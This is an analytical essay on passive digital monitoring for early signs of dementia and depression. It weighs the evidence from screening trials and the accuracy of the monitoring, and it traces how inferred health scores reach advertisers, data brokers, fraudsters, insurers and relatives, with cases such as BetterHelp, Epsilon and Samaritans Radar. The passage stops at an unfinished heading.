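Someone who learns of their condition early can decide who will manage their money, say what care they would want and discuss these choices with their family while they can still participate fully. Doctors can sometimes treat the cause. An editorial described in Neurology Reviews' *USPSTF again deems evidence insufficient to recommend cognitive impairment screening* (2020) estimated that about 10% of cognitive impairment has causes that are at least partly reversible.

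Early detection could also give people access to trials of new treatments. Ford and colleagues report that 71% of the people who had a brain scan for one large trial of an Alzheimer's drug did not qualify. A cheap way to find likely candidates would spare many people an unnecessary scan and might speed up the research.

Protection from fraud is another plausible benefit. A person who knows their judgement is getting worse can ask their bank to query large transfers, or give a trusted relative power of attorney before anyone tries to defraud them. But the main screening trials measured outcomes such as quality of life, mood and diagnoses, not money lost, so they can't show how much protection early detection provides.

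### Ten principles for judging a screening programme

Screening means looking for disease among people who seem well. In 1968, Wilson and Jungner set out ten principles, written for the World Health Organization, for judging whether a screening programme is worthwhile, and health authorities still use them. Ford and colleagues applied them to digital methods of detecting dementia early, including passive monitoring, and concluded that using these methods at scale would not meet the principles.

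| Principle | Assessment by Ford and colleagues in 2023 |
|---|---|
| The condition is an important health problem | Met for dementia with symptoms |
| An accepted treatment exists | Not met |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Not met, as services already struggle with demand |
| The disease has a recognisable early stage | Partly met |
| A suitable test exists | Not met, because cheap and unobtrusive methods are not accurate enough |
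| The population finds the test acceptable | Not established |
| Doctors understand how the disease develops | Not met for individual patients |
| Doctors agree on whom to treat | Not met, as the early diagnostic categories are contentious |
| The cost is reasonable | Unclear |
| The search for cases continues over time | Doubtful, because devices become obsolete and some people have none |

Ford and colleagues argue that these principles apply to any systematic search for undetected disease, including one run by an insurer or a technology company through an app that people choose to install, and not only to national health programmes. One reason is that other people bear part of the cost. They cite a statement by British doctors' organisations that 91% of doctors had used public health service time to discuss patients' private screening results, though only 13% thought this was appropriate.

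But the objection has some force, because an informed adult may reasonably want an uncertain answer that a health service should not press on everyone. The principles therefore apply most strongly against monitoring that starts by default, since many of the people it flags never asked to be assessed.

### Whether treatment now justifies early detection

When Ford and colleagues wrote their review, they could not point to any treatment that effectively changed the course of dementia. Two antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, have since come into use. They target amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and regulators have approved them only for the early stages of the disease. If they work well, people whose disease is found late miss a valuable treatment.

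In April 2026, Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* reviewed 17 trials of these drugs with 20,342 participants and concluded that they probably make little to no difference to memory and thinking after 18 months. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people who took the drugs, compared with 12 per 1,000 on a placebo. Many of these cases may have been visible only on a scan, and the drugs did not increase deaths.

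Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the review's method. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports that only two of the 17 trials tested the antibodies now in use, and 12 tested drugs that had missed their main goal. An average dominated by failed drugs is a poor guide to the two that succeeded. European and British regulators still support using both drugs to slow decline, and newer data suggest modest benefits beyond 18 months. But Robert Howard, a professor of old age psychiatry at University College London, points out that the benefits in individual trials were also small, about 2% of the range of the cognitive tests.

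The pooled effect on cognition was 0.11 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a random patient on the drug would do better than a random patient on the placebo about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the drug did nothing. The two current drugs may well have a larger effect. But the trials compared a drug with a placebo, so they do not show that people found through screening do better than people who see a doctor after noticing symptoms.

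Most people flagged by monitoring could not take these drugs. In the example with 7% prevalence, 560 of the 1,490 flagged people have dementia. According to Ford and colleagues, 60 to 70% of dementia is Alzheimer's disease. Applied Clinical Trials reports estimates that only 5 to 15% of people with Alzheimer's would have qualified for the trials, which here means between 17 and 59 people. The number would be higher if monitoring found people at an earlier stage or if doctors treated patients whom the trials would have excluded, but most flags would still not lead to treatment with an antibody.

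The economic case for early detection also depends on treatment. Ford and colleagues cite an estimate that early detection could bring the United States $2.62 trillion in benefits over 20 years, but the estimate assumes that treatment cuts the rate of progression to dementia, and then to moderate dementia, by 30%.

### Whether a flag predicts dementia

Even a correct flag for MCI leaves the person's future uncertain. Ford and colleagues report that up to 18% of people with MCI return to normal cognition. If 10% of those still without dementia developed it each year, 41% would have it after five years.

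New blood tests may make a flag easier to check. *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved one for Alzheimer's disease, but that tests for the other diseases that cause dementia are still lacking. Suppose a blood test detected dementia with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and all 1,490 flagged people took it. It would confirm 504 of the 560 correct flags and clear 837 of the 930 false alarms, raising the positive predictive value to 84%.

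This calculation is too optimistic because the blood test detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in the body, not dementia. Ford and colleagues point out that amyloid plaques also occur in the brains of people who die without dementia. Software might flag a healthy 70-year-old because of a new keyboard, and a positive blood test might then make the false alarm far more convincing.

The accuracy of passive monitoring is still uncertain. *Passive digital health technologies for Alzheimer's disease screening and diagnosis* (Matias, Prociów and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies, mostly of wearable and home sensors, with a median of 87 participants. Among the 19 studies that reported performance, median sensitivity and specificity were between 80 and 90%, much like the figures in the worked example. But the researchers in these studies tested their models on people from the same groups they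 used for training, so the results would probably be worse in other groups.

In *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care*, Barnes, Karliner and colleagues (2025) used software that reads medical records to find older patients at high risk of undiagnosed dementia in two US health systems, and invited some of them for an assessment. About 30% of those invited completed it. Of these, roughly a fifth had possible dementia, and just under a third had results consistent with MCI. The other half had neither. Software that has only browsing and typing data may well do worse, because it lacks the diagnoses and prescriptions in medical records.

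### Who misses out and who refuses

Ford and colleagues warned that digital detection could widen health inequalities, because minority groups are under-represented in the data used to develop it. At one of their two sites, Barnes and colleagues used a lower threshold for Black patients so that the software would find the same share of cases among them as among other patients. Even so, older, Black, Asian and Spanish-speaking patients were 52% to 74% less likely to complete the assessment than their comparison groups. A company that checks only whether its software is equally accurate for everyone would miss this difference in use.

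People also disagree about whether they want to know if they have dementia. *Cognitive Screening in Older Adults* (Halsey, 2023) describes a US poll in which most older adults thought everyone aged 65 and over should have yearly dementia screening, yet more than half greatly feared a positive result. Many volunteers interviewed for *Motivation, Worries and Digital Affinity in Cognitive Screening* had seen dementia in their own families and hoped that early detection would improve their chances of treatment. A participant in *Dilemmas of early dementia screening among community-dwelling older adults* said, "I'd rather not know," and expected a bad result to mean constant worry.

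People's actions suggest more reluctance than the poll does. Ford and colleagues report that in a large screening trial in Indiana, 38% of eligible people refused to take part. Two thirds of those who tested positive then refused a full assessment, and these people were more likely to live alone. Passive monitoring may therefore be best at finding the people least willing to act on the result.

### What the screening trials found

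The Indiana trial, reported in *Risks and benefits of screening for dementia in primary care* (Fowler, Perkins and colleagues, 2020), directly tested whether screening helps. Researchers randomly assigned 4,005 patients aged 65 or over to a short memory test or to no screening, and offered a full assessment to those who tested positive. A year later, there was no detectable difference in quality of life between the groups. Screening had not led to more advance care planning or made doctors more likely to recognise dementia. It also did not appear to do harm, as both groups had similar symptoms of depression and anxiety.

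However, the trial could provide little evidence about the people who tested positive. They made up 8% of those screened, according to NEJM Clinician, which is about 160 people. After the refusals, only about 50 had a full assessment. Even a large benefit to 50 people would barely change the average for a group of 2,008.

The trial could also have missed harm to people who tested positive. If each of them had scored two points higher on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, the group's average would have risen by only 0.16 points, which is less than the trial's margin of error of 0.19. The result is reassuring about offering people a test, but it does not show that a false alarm is harmless.

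Indiana University School of Medicine's *Study sheds new light on impact of Alzheimer's screening for caregivers* (2026) describes a later trial by Fowler's group that followed 1,808 patients, each with a relative who would probably become their carer. Over two years, screening the patients did not make the relatives more anxious or depressed, but it did not prepare them better for caring either. Fowler argues that early diagnosis may help families when it leads to treatment and continuing support, and that offering a test is not enough.

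The trial by Boustani and colleagues comes closest to passive monitoring. In nine clinics with 5,325 older patients, software searched medical records for signs of undetected dementia. Where doctors saw only the software's flags, 10.3% of patients were newly diagnosed with dementia or MCI within a year, compared with 12.4% under usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. Other clinics used the flags and also invited patients to answer ten questions about their memory and daily life. In those clinics, 15.4% were diagnosed, and the odds of a diagnosis were 31% higher than under usual care.

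Only 21% of the patients in those clinics completed the questionnaire, and no clinic used it without the software. The trial therefore can't show whether the software contributed anything. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made doctors trust the software more. They measured how many patients received a diagnosis but not whether the diagnosis improved their lives.

Boustani and colleagues describe another trial, in New York, in which a brief cognitive test more than tripled the odds that patients would receive further tests, a diagnosis or other dementia care. Those patients had already complained about their memory or thinking. The evidence is therefore better for testing people who have noticed a problem than for monitoring everyone else.

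Any benefit also depends on the care that follows. In the example with 7% prevalence, a health service that assessed everyone the software flagged would assess 930 people without dementia, and patients with symptoms might wait longer. Some of the 18 health professionals in England interviewed for *Key Considerations When Developing and Implementing Digital Technology for Early Detection* (Wilson, Tolley and colleagues, 2023) saw little point in detecting dementia early if they had no effective treatment to offer.

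Even a correct diagnosis may not reach the patient. *Dementia Diagnosis Underreporting and Care Engagement and Planning Among Older Adults* (2026) notes that stigma and poor communication often leave people unaware of a dementia diagnosis in their medical records. Better-organised care also has limits. Wake Forest Baptist's *The D-CARE Trial Finds No Differences Between Dementia Care Approaches* (2025) reports that such care made carers more confident but did not reduce their strain or patients' behavioural symptoms over 18 months.

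### Why the answer may differ for low mood

Depression meets the treatment principle much better than dementia does, because talking therapies and medication help many people and can lead to full recovery. A false alarm about depression is also easier to correct, because someone flagged for low mood can answer a short questionnaire the same day, while the wait for a dementia assessment may be months.

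False alarms would still be common. Suppose the software that Zhang and colleagues tested on students monitored 10,000 adults with the same 82% sensitivity and 79% specificity. If 7.1% of the adults were depressed, it would flag 582 people with depression, miss 128 and raise 1,951 false alarms. Only 23% of the people it flagged would be depressed, compared with about 77% among the students. The 7.1% figure includes anyone depressed at some point in a year. Fewer people are depressed in any given week, so the share of correct flags would be even lower in a weekly check.

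Missed cases may matter more when monitoring mood than when monitoring memory. A few months' delay in detecting slow cognitive decline may make little difference, but a person with severe depression can be in danger within days. If they or their family take the absence of a flag to mean that all is well, monitoring could delay a call for help.

Mood also changes quickly, so a flag that is correct on Monday may be out of date by the time a counsellor calls the following week. Ordinary sadness after an argument or a bereavement often passes without treatment, and a system with a threshold low enough to catch every dip would treat much of this sadness as a medical problem. The system could wait until a low mood had lasted two weeks, the period the PHQ-9 covers, but it would then lose some of the advantage of early warning.

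These fluctuations also make it easy to overestimate the benefit of monitoring. Software flags people when they seem to be at their lowest, and many would feel better a month later whatever anyone did. A company that reported only how its flagged users improved would take credit for those recoveries. A fair trial would randomly assign some people to passive monitoring and others to a short monthly mood questionnaire, offer both groups the same care, and compare how they were doing a year later.

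## Tracing who can obtain an inferred health state

A prediction about someone's memory or mood is health information, whether or not it helps them, and anyone who obtains it can use it. People normally protect health information by choosing whom to tell. This doesn't work when software infers the information, because the person hasn't told anyone and may not know there is anything to tell.

### How an inference creates new information

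Suppose a 68-year-old woman watches cookery videos every evening, and the platform logs her pauses to resume each video where she left off. A model trained on other people's logs compares her logs from recent months with those from the previous year and estimates that she has a high risk of cognitive decline. She has not seen a doctor, and her family has noticed nothing. The platform now holds a new inference about her memory, which she had no chance to keep private.

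Searches can build up a similar picture over years. Someone may look for retirement advice at 65, walking holidays soon afterwards, cruises and mobility aids in their seventies, and incontinence products after a fall. A company that keeps all these searches can follow the person's growing frailty, even though no single search is a medical record. Several companies may each hold part of this history. Libert analysed more than 80,000 health-related web pages in 2015 and found that 91% sent data to third parties.

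The same problem arises inside medicine. *Algorithmic identification of persons with dementia for research recruitment* (London, Karlawish and colleagues, 2024) examines software that searches medical records for people who could join dementia studies. A doctor treating a breathing problem might note that the patient asked the same question many times. Software can use that note to estimate the patient's probability of dementia, even though nobody has mentioned their memory. Some health systems ask patients for general permission to use their records in research, but London and colleagues consider this weak consent because patients can't know what researchers will later infer.

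Telling the patient is also difficult. A researcher who phones and explains why may frighten someone who does not have dementia, but hiding the reason would be deceptive. London and colleagues therefore suggest using the score only to see people earlier for the yearly check-up that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, already offers. The clinic would record an appointment priority rather than a suspected diagnosis, and the doctor would ask for consent before testing anyone's memory. People the software missed would wait longer, but nobody would hear from a stranger on the phone that they might have dementia. This requires a clinic to send people to, which a video platform usually doesn't have.

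### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, helps explain what is wrong with the platform's score even if nobody has stolen or leaked anything. According to the theory, privacy requires information to flow by the norms of the setting it came from, but does not require secrecy. A patient who describes her memory lapses to a doctor has lost no privacy, but she would lose some if the doctor told her employer about them.

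Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, its type, and the terms on which it moves. Changing any of these can break the norm for that flow.

| Feature | Watching a video | Selling a dementia score |
|---|---|---|
| Person described | The viewer | The viewer |
| Sender | The viewer's browser | The platform |
| Recipient | The platform | An insurer |
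| Type of information | Videos played and paused | Estimated risk of dementia |
| Terms | To play videos and suggest others | For payment, without the viewer's knowledge |

A platform that kept the score to itself would still have changed the type of information and its purpose. Using data or predictions for a purpose other than the one they were collected for is called secondary use. A platform could therefore keep a promise never to share data with third parties and still fail to respect its viewers' privacy.

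The theory is harder to apply where norms are unsettled or changing. Once health-targeted advertising is common enough, companies can argue that users have come to expect it. Nissenbaum asks whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting and the people in it. A dementia score does not help a viewer watch a cookery video, but it might help one who had asked for an early warning. The same calculation could therefore be acceptable in a product she had chosen for that purpose.

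### Why refusing to take part may not protect someone

A model needs health data from some people before it can make inferences about others. Suppose 1,000 volunteers share their viewing logs, and clinicians find that 10% of them have mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Among the 100 volunteers who often rewind and repeat the same searches, 30% have it. A platform with this result can apply it to a man who refused to join the study. If his log shows the same pattern, the platform's estimate of the probability that he has MCI rises from 10% to 30%.

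His refusal kept his data out of the study, but the findings could still be applied to him. To prevent that, he would have to stop the platform from logging him at all. The estimate would also hardly change if one of the volunteers later withdrew. A fair study needs each volunteer's consent, but that consent can't authorise someone else to use the model on the rest of the population.

Advertisers already use data about some people to find others. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged in 2023 that the online counselling service BetterHelp had given Facebook its customers' email addresses and disclosed that they had previously been in therapy. BetterHelp had Facebook show its advertisements to similar people, which helped BetterHelp gain tens of thousands of paying customers. The people who saw the advertisements had not told BetterHelp anything about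 their mental health.

### What a language model inferred from people's phones

A person whose phone holds little data can still appear in the data on a friend's phone. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) measured what an app could infer from data people agree to share with it. They built an app called Priva-See to imitate what an advertising company might do, and 465 adults in the United States installed it on their phones.

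The app asked for access to photos, calendars, contacts and location, as well as reminders on iPhones. It did not read browsing or search histories. From each phone it uploaded ten photos, the current location, and up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries and reminders. It chose photos likely to be revealing, such as screenshots, favourites and pictures in folders with names like "private" or "secret".

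Two freely available language models then drafted inferences about health, politics, relationships and other sensitive subjects. A further step selected the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be true. The whole process took less than three minutes on average. Participants rated how accurate each inference was and how comfortable they were with it, then read the model's explanation. The researchers deleted the data afterwards.

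Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate, and the rest as neither. The inferences were most often about location and money, but 8.5% concerned medical conditions and 2.6% mental health, together about 260 inferences.

The evidence was often mundane. The model correctly inferred attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from one participant's calendar entry celebrating two months on Concerta. It inferred from a contact listed under "Rheumatoid Center" that the user or someone close to them had rheumatoid arthritis. An entry with a name and the word "Ultrasound" revealed that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant, although she had not installed the app or agreed to anything. Almost a quarter of all inferences were about "you or someone close to you".

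Radway and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as a lower bound because large companies have more data and computing power. That may be true of the same task, but Priva-See had the advantage of choosing its five best guesses. Some guesses were easy, such as that a person owned a home in the suburbs, and "someone close to you" could refer to many people. An insurer or advertiser interested in dementia would need to answer the same question about everyone. Participants could also confirm only what they already knew, so they could not have reliably rated an inference about an undiagnosed illness. The study therefore shows that software can uncover facts people have not told an app, but not that it can detect conditions they are unaware of.

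Participants felt comfortable with 66% of accurate inferences, compared with 27% of extremely inaccurate ones. Those who disliked an accurate inference usually said the subject was sensitive. After using the app, participants were less willing to share all four types of data. The drop was largest for photos and smallest for contacts, which few had wanted to share before. About half said they would change the permissions they gave apps, 28% said they would not, and 13 people had become more comfortable with sharing.

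These intentions may not last. The researchers had no comparison group and asked people about their intentions immediately after showing them the inferences. They acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their concern. About half of the eligible recruits never took part. Only 8.6% of participants, or about 40 people, were 65 or older, so the study provides little evidence about how older adults would react.

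### Predictions that are wrong or that nobody reads

A health prediction can raise privacy concerns even when only a machine has seen it. The concern is weak if software calculates a score on the person's own device, does nothing with it and deletes it, but companies rarely calculate scores they don't plan to use. Software can use a score to choose an advertisement, set a price or reject an application, and the person is then treated differently although no employee has read their name. If the company keeps the score, employees, courts and thieves may be able to read it years later.

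An insurer who receives a wrong prediction that someone has a condition can't tell that it is wrong and will treat them as if they had the condition, even though the prediction reveals no secret. London and colleagues warn that people wrongly identified as having dementia may suffer distress, stigma and unnecessary tests. One Priva-See participant, whose income the software had overestimated, worried about what the tax authorities or a burglar would conclude from the estimate.

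Some wrong predictions also contain some truth. London and colleagues cite a study of people whom an algorithm had wrongly flagged for dementia. About half of them reported memory problems, and about 30% received a dementia diagnosis within two years. In Priva-See, 12% of the errors were true of someone else, such as a participant's husband.

Whether a prediction is accurate still affects which remedy a person needs. Someone with a wrong prediction needs a way to correct it with everyone who received it. Correction doesn't help when the prediction is right, so the only protection then is to keep it from reaching the wrong people.

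### A map of possible recipients

To find out who could receive a prediction, a designer or reviewer can list every place that holds the activity log or the score. For each place, they should ask who can read the data, who can buy it and who could force the company to hand it over.

| Recipient | What they could obtain | Route |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's staff | The log and the score | Access to the database |
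| Analytics vendors | Page titles, clicks and identifiers | Tracking code in a website or app |
| Advertisers | A group of people to target | An advertising platform's selection tools |
| Data brokers | Names with a health label | Purchase from apps, websites or other brokers |
| Fraudsters | Names of likely victims | Purchase from a broker |
| Thieves | Everything the company has kept | A security breach |
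| Insurers and employers | A risk score | Purchase, or an app that people use in return for a discount |
| Courts | The log and the score | A legal order |
| Relatives | A warning, or whatever is on the screen | Family alerts and shared devices |

### Staff, analytics vendors and advertisers

Healthcare Dive reports that Cerebral, an online mental health provider, failed to block former employees from patient records. According to the FTC, tracking tools on Cerebral's website and apps also sent information about nearly 3.2 million people, including names, prescription histories and insurance details, to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million to settle the allegations, which also covered its cancellation policies.

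Tracking tools are small pieces of code that a website's owner adds to measure visits or advertising. They can automatically send data to the tool's vendor when someone opens a page. If a memory-monitoring app put a tracker on a page called "Your memory may be changing", the vendor could learn from the page title who had been flagged, even if the developer never shared the score.

BetterHelp promised to keep customers' data private, but the FTC alleged that it went beyond using trackers and gave their health questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. BetterHelp did not limit how these companies could use the data, so they were free to use it for their own research. The FTC's final order required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million and banned it from sharing health data for advertising.

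The case against the health website Healthline comes closest to one about activity logs, because the data was what people read. Healthline settled with California's attorney general in July 2025, and the settlement included a significant penalty (Goodwin, 2025). According to the National Law Review, the state alleged that Healthline shared data with more than a dozen advertising companies even after users had opted out in all three available ways. Hogan Lovells' *CCPA compliance in the health sector* lists "Newly Diagnosed with HIV? Important Things to Know" among the article titles shared. A recipient could guess at a diagnosis from such a title without using machine learning.

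Advertisers ask a platform to show an advertisement to people with certain interests, and the platform finds those people, often without giving the advertiser their names. But if a company advertises memory pills only to people the platform has classified as forgetful, the company learns that anyone who clicks on the advertisement is in that group. If they then order the pills, the company also gets their name and address.

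### Data brokers and fraud

Data brokers collect personal information and sell it to other companies, usually without dealing with the people concerned. In 2015, journalists at the Philadelphia television station 6abc paid $500 for the names, addresses, ages and email addresses of 500 people believed to have diabetes and 500 believed to have asthma.

Kim (2023), in *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data*, contacted 37 brokers, and 11 were willing and able to sell her mental health data about other people. One advertised the names and postal addresses of people with depression, bipolar disorder and anxiety. Another charged 20 cents a record for an order of 10,000 and 6 cents a record for 435,780. The ten most responsive brokers asked what she wanted the data for, but she saw little sign that they checked her answers. Kim had found most of the firms by searching for sellers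 of health data, so her results do not show what share of all brokers would sell mental health data.

Brokers have also sold lists of people with dementia. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025), the Texas company Datamasters bought and resold health lists, including one with 435,245 postal addresses labelled "Alzheimer's". Its general prices started at $40 per thousand names. In Infosecurity Magazine's *California Shuts Down Health Data Resales By Unregistered Brokers*, Michael Macko, the agency's head of enforcement, calls the resale of such lists "a recipe for trouble". But the agency fined Datamasters $45,000 for failing to register as a broker, not for labelling people as having Alzheimer's.

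The order does not explain how Datamasters' suppliers decided who had the disease. They may have used surveys, purchases, diagnoses or guesses. The case therefore shows that there is a market for the label, but not that anyone has produced it from activity logs. Brokers do sell inferences about other traits. Willkie (2026) reports that California fined LocateSmarter, a broker whose products included inferences about whether people were "litigious".

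The best-documented harm is fraud. Epsilon, one of the world's largest marketing companies, used algorithms to predict who would respond to a client's mailings. From 2008 to 2017, some of its employees knowingly sold lists of likely responders to senders of fake prize notices and astrology letters. Epsilon admitted selling more than 30 million people's data to such schemes, which disproportionately affected older and vulnerable people, according to the Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes* (2021). Some of the data came from charities and other legitimate clients. A second marketing company, KBM Group, also reached an agreement with prosecutors, according to Yuma News Now's *Justice Department files cases against marketing company and executives*.

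Two Epsilon employees later went to prison, one for ten years and the other for four. The Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* (2024) describes one client who used nearly 100 of their lists to take more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people. The average loss was about $109 per person, but the scheme defrauded more than 12,000 of them over 20 times each.

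Epsilon's algorithms predicted who would answer a letter, without needing any explicit reference to health. But dementia can make people more susceptible to deceptive marketing, so a model trained on who answers scam letters may select people with failing memories even if nobody intended it to. Prosecutors did not state in their announcements how many victims had cognitive impairment, so this explanation is plausible but not established. The possibility means that a company could promise never to infer dementia and still sell a list that is just as useful to a fraudster.

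### Thieves

Hackers can steal data even from a company with honest staff and no advertising. Radway and colleagues describe Gravy Analytics, a data broker that the FTC sanctioned in 2024 for selling location data it had collected without people's consent, including visits to medical offices. In 2025, hackers stole terabytes of location data from the company. The data came from thousands of popular apps, including games, the dating app Tinder and several pregnancy trackers. Few of the apps' users had probably heard of Gravy Analytics.

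People can't cancel a stolen prediction of dementia the way they can change a stolen password, and the prediction may become more useful to a criminal as their memory gets worse. The risk grows with the number of years of data a company keeps, whatever it intends to do with the data.

### Insurers, employers and courts

Long-term-care insurance pays for help at home or in a nursing home, which many people with dementia eventually need. An insurer that could predict dementia from browsing data would have a reason to refuse applicants or charge them more. Kim mentions investigative reporting that brokers have sold data to health insurers, so there is a way for such data to reach insurers. But there seems to be no published case of an insurer refusing long-term-care cover because of a cognitive score inferred from online activity.

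The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because applicants rarely learn which data an insurer used. Insurers can also argue that if people could see their scores and insurers could not, those with high scores would be more likely to buy cover, and premiums would rise for everyone else. An insurer might respond by offering a discount to applicants who share a low score. Once most healthy people had accepted, it could treat a refusal as a sign of higher risk, and people who kept their scores private would pay more.

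Companies have already shared data from other products that record people continuously. California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026), lists a $12.75 million penalty against General Motors over how it shared data from connected cars. A company that offers memory monitoring would be similarly tempted to sell records that customers had provided for another purpose.

Employers could obtain inferences about workers' health by buying data from brokers, offering staff a wellness app or monitoring their work computers. They might treat a low mood score as a warning of future sick leave, or slower typing as a reason not to promote someone. Both uses are plausible, but the documented cases of health data reaching advertisers and fraudsters are not evidence that employers have adopted them. Automated scoring has already discriminated against women applying for jobs, though not on the basis of inferred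 health.

A court could order a company to hand over its records. In a dispute about a will, for example, a disappointed relative might ask for the activity log from the month the person signed it. The log might help expose someone who had exploited a confused parent, or it might cast doubt on a sound decision because the person had been typing slowly. Kim notes reports of brokers selling data to law enforcement, which suggests that the authorities may sometimes obtain data without a court order. A company can't refuse every legal demand, but it will have no score to hand over if it never calculated one or has already deleted it.

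### Relatives

Relatives may learn of a prediction without any leak, because some products are designed to tell them. Samsung intends its dementia feature to warn families as well as users. On a shared tablet, a series of advertisements for care homes could accidentally lead a daughter to suspect that her father has dementia. She might arrange a doctor's appointment or look more closely at his bank account. Unlike an advertiser, she knows exactly who he is, and he may depend on her for help.

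## Judging the effect on a person's control over their own life

If software flags a possible problem with a man's memory and his daughter finds out, she may start making decisions for him. He then loses some control over his own life, even though no data has leaked and she means well. People can also lose control when they avoid certain pages because they know someone is watching, or when a company uses their low mood or confusion to steer their choices.

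### How people behave when they know someone is watching

Much of the evidence dates from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed the scale of the agency's internet surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs. Monthly views had risen to about 3.0 million just before the disclosures. Within two months they fell by more than a quarter, to 2.2 million, and 14 months later they were still below 2.5 million.

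Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* examines Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. Raters judged how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the terms rated riskiest fell by about two points on Google's 100-point index. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that raters considered personally sensitive, which is closer to what someone worried about their health might do.

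Both studies used totals, so they can't show who stopped reading or why. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have temporarily raised interest in terrorism, in which case part of the fall in Wikipedia views would have happened anyway. People may also fear surveillance by a security agency far more than monitoring that produces a memory score.

More recent evidence comes from schools that monitor students' computers. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights organisation, about eight in ten students said they were more careful about what they searched for when they knew they were being monitored. About six in ten said they held back their true thoughts. Both figures are self-reported. Student Privacy Compass warns that fear of being watched or flagged could undermine the wellbeing that schools want to protect.

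People who know that their online activity is being monitored for signs of illness may avoid the searches that would help them most. Someone worried about their memory might not look up the symptoms of dementia, and someone with depression might not search for a counsellor. A viewer who knows that rewinding lowers their score might stop rewinding and lose track of the programme, while the software records an improvement. There seems to be no published study of how often this happens when software scores people's cognition.

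### When relatives act on a flag

A relative who receives a warning may take over someone's banking, question whether they should drive, or insist on coming to every appointment. These steps can protect a person with dementia. But a healthy person may have to prove that nothing is wrong, which is hard once relatives read ordinary mistakes as symptoms.

Suppose software flags a healthy man, and his daughter knows that 38% of such flags are correct, as in the earlier example. She starts watching for unpaid bills. Suppose also that a healthy person has a 30% chance of missing a bill in any month, a person with dementia has a 60% chance, and the months are independent. Over a year, her father misses a bill in four of the twelve months, about what we would expect of a healthy person.

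Each month with a missed bill doubles the odds that he has dementia. If the daughter counts only the four months with missed bills, her estimate rises from 38% to 91%. But each month without a missed bill should lower the odds, because such a month is more likely if he is healthy. If she also counts the other eight months, her estimate falls to 10%. The full year of bills is therefore reassuring, but a worried relative is likely to remember only the missed ones.

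Acting on a wrong conclusion from monitoring can make the mistake harder to correct. If a daughter takes over her father's bills because she wrongly believes his cognition is declining, he loses practice at managing money and has no chance to show that he can still do it. If he objects, she may take his irritation as another symptom.

*Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies* (Felber, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 156 papers on technology for older people at home. In several of them, older people feared that using it would make others see them as frail or forgetful. Some worried about "eyes watching" even when there were no cameras. They wanted to be able to switch the technology off and control how much data it collected. Most of the papers concerned sensors and robots, not activity logs, but an activity log can also give relatives a view of someone's daily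 life.

### When a company uses mood to steer someone

A company that detects a low mood could use that moment to sell something rather than offer help. In 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how the company could identify when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by emotional state. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2025 that the company had shared such signals with advertisers, who might show a girl a beauty product after she deleted a selfie. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected her account. The public evidence shows that a platform considered such inferences commercially useful, but it doesn't establish how much advertisers used them.

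Platforms can also influence mood, though perhaps only slightly. In an experiment published in 2014, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' Facebook feeds without the users knowing they were taking part. People who saw fewer positive posts used about 0.1% fewer positive words in their own. The effect could be larger than this average for people who are already depressed, but the experiment did not test this.

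A company may take advantage of people's depression or confusion without intending to. Software that tries different times for a subscription offer might learn that some people accept more often late at night, after hours of aimless browsing, when they may be depressed or confused.

Using a person's predicted mood to influence them is not always manipulation. The app that Treves and his colleagues are developing would also use a predicted low mood to change how a teenager thinks. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the method would still work if the company explained it. An app can tell a teenager that it is suggesting an exercise because they seem low, but a shop that gave the same reason for showing an advertisement would probably lose the sale.

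### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app for people worried about their friends on Twitter. After someone signed up, the app scanned the tweets of every account they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "tired of being alone". If it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to respond.

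Samaritans did not ask or tell the people whose tweets its app scanned. It pointed out that the tweets were public, and a friend might miss a cry for help posted in the middle of the night. But many people with mental health problems objected that someone who follows an account isn't necessarily a friend. A stalker or a former partner could sign up and learn when their target was most vulnerable. Some users said that they would stop talking openly about their mental health on Twitter, and they would then have lost the support they found there.

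Samaritans first responded by letting people opt out. To opt out, they had to know that the app existed and contact the charity. This meant that people in distress had to act to avoid monitoring that someone else had chosen. Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and closed it permanently the following March. It had run too briefly to show whether the alerts helped anyone.

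### What happens when schools receive the alerts

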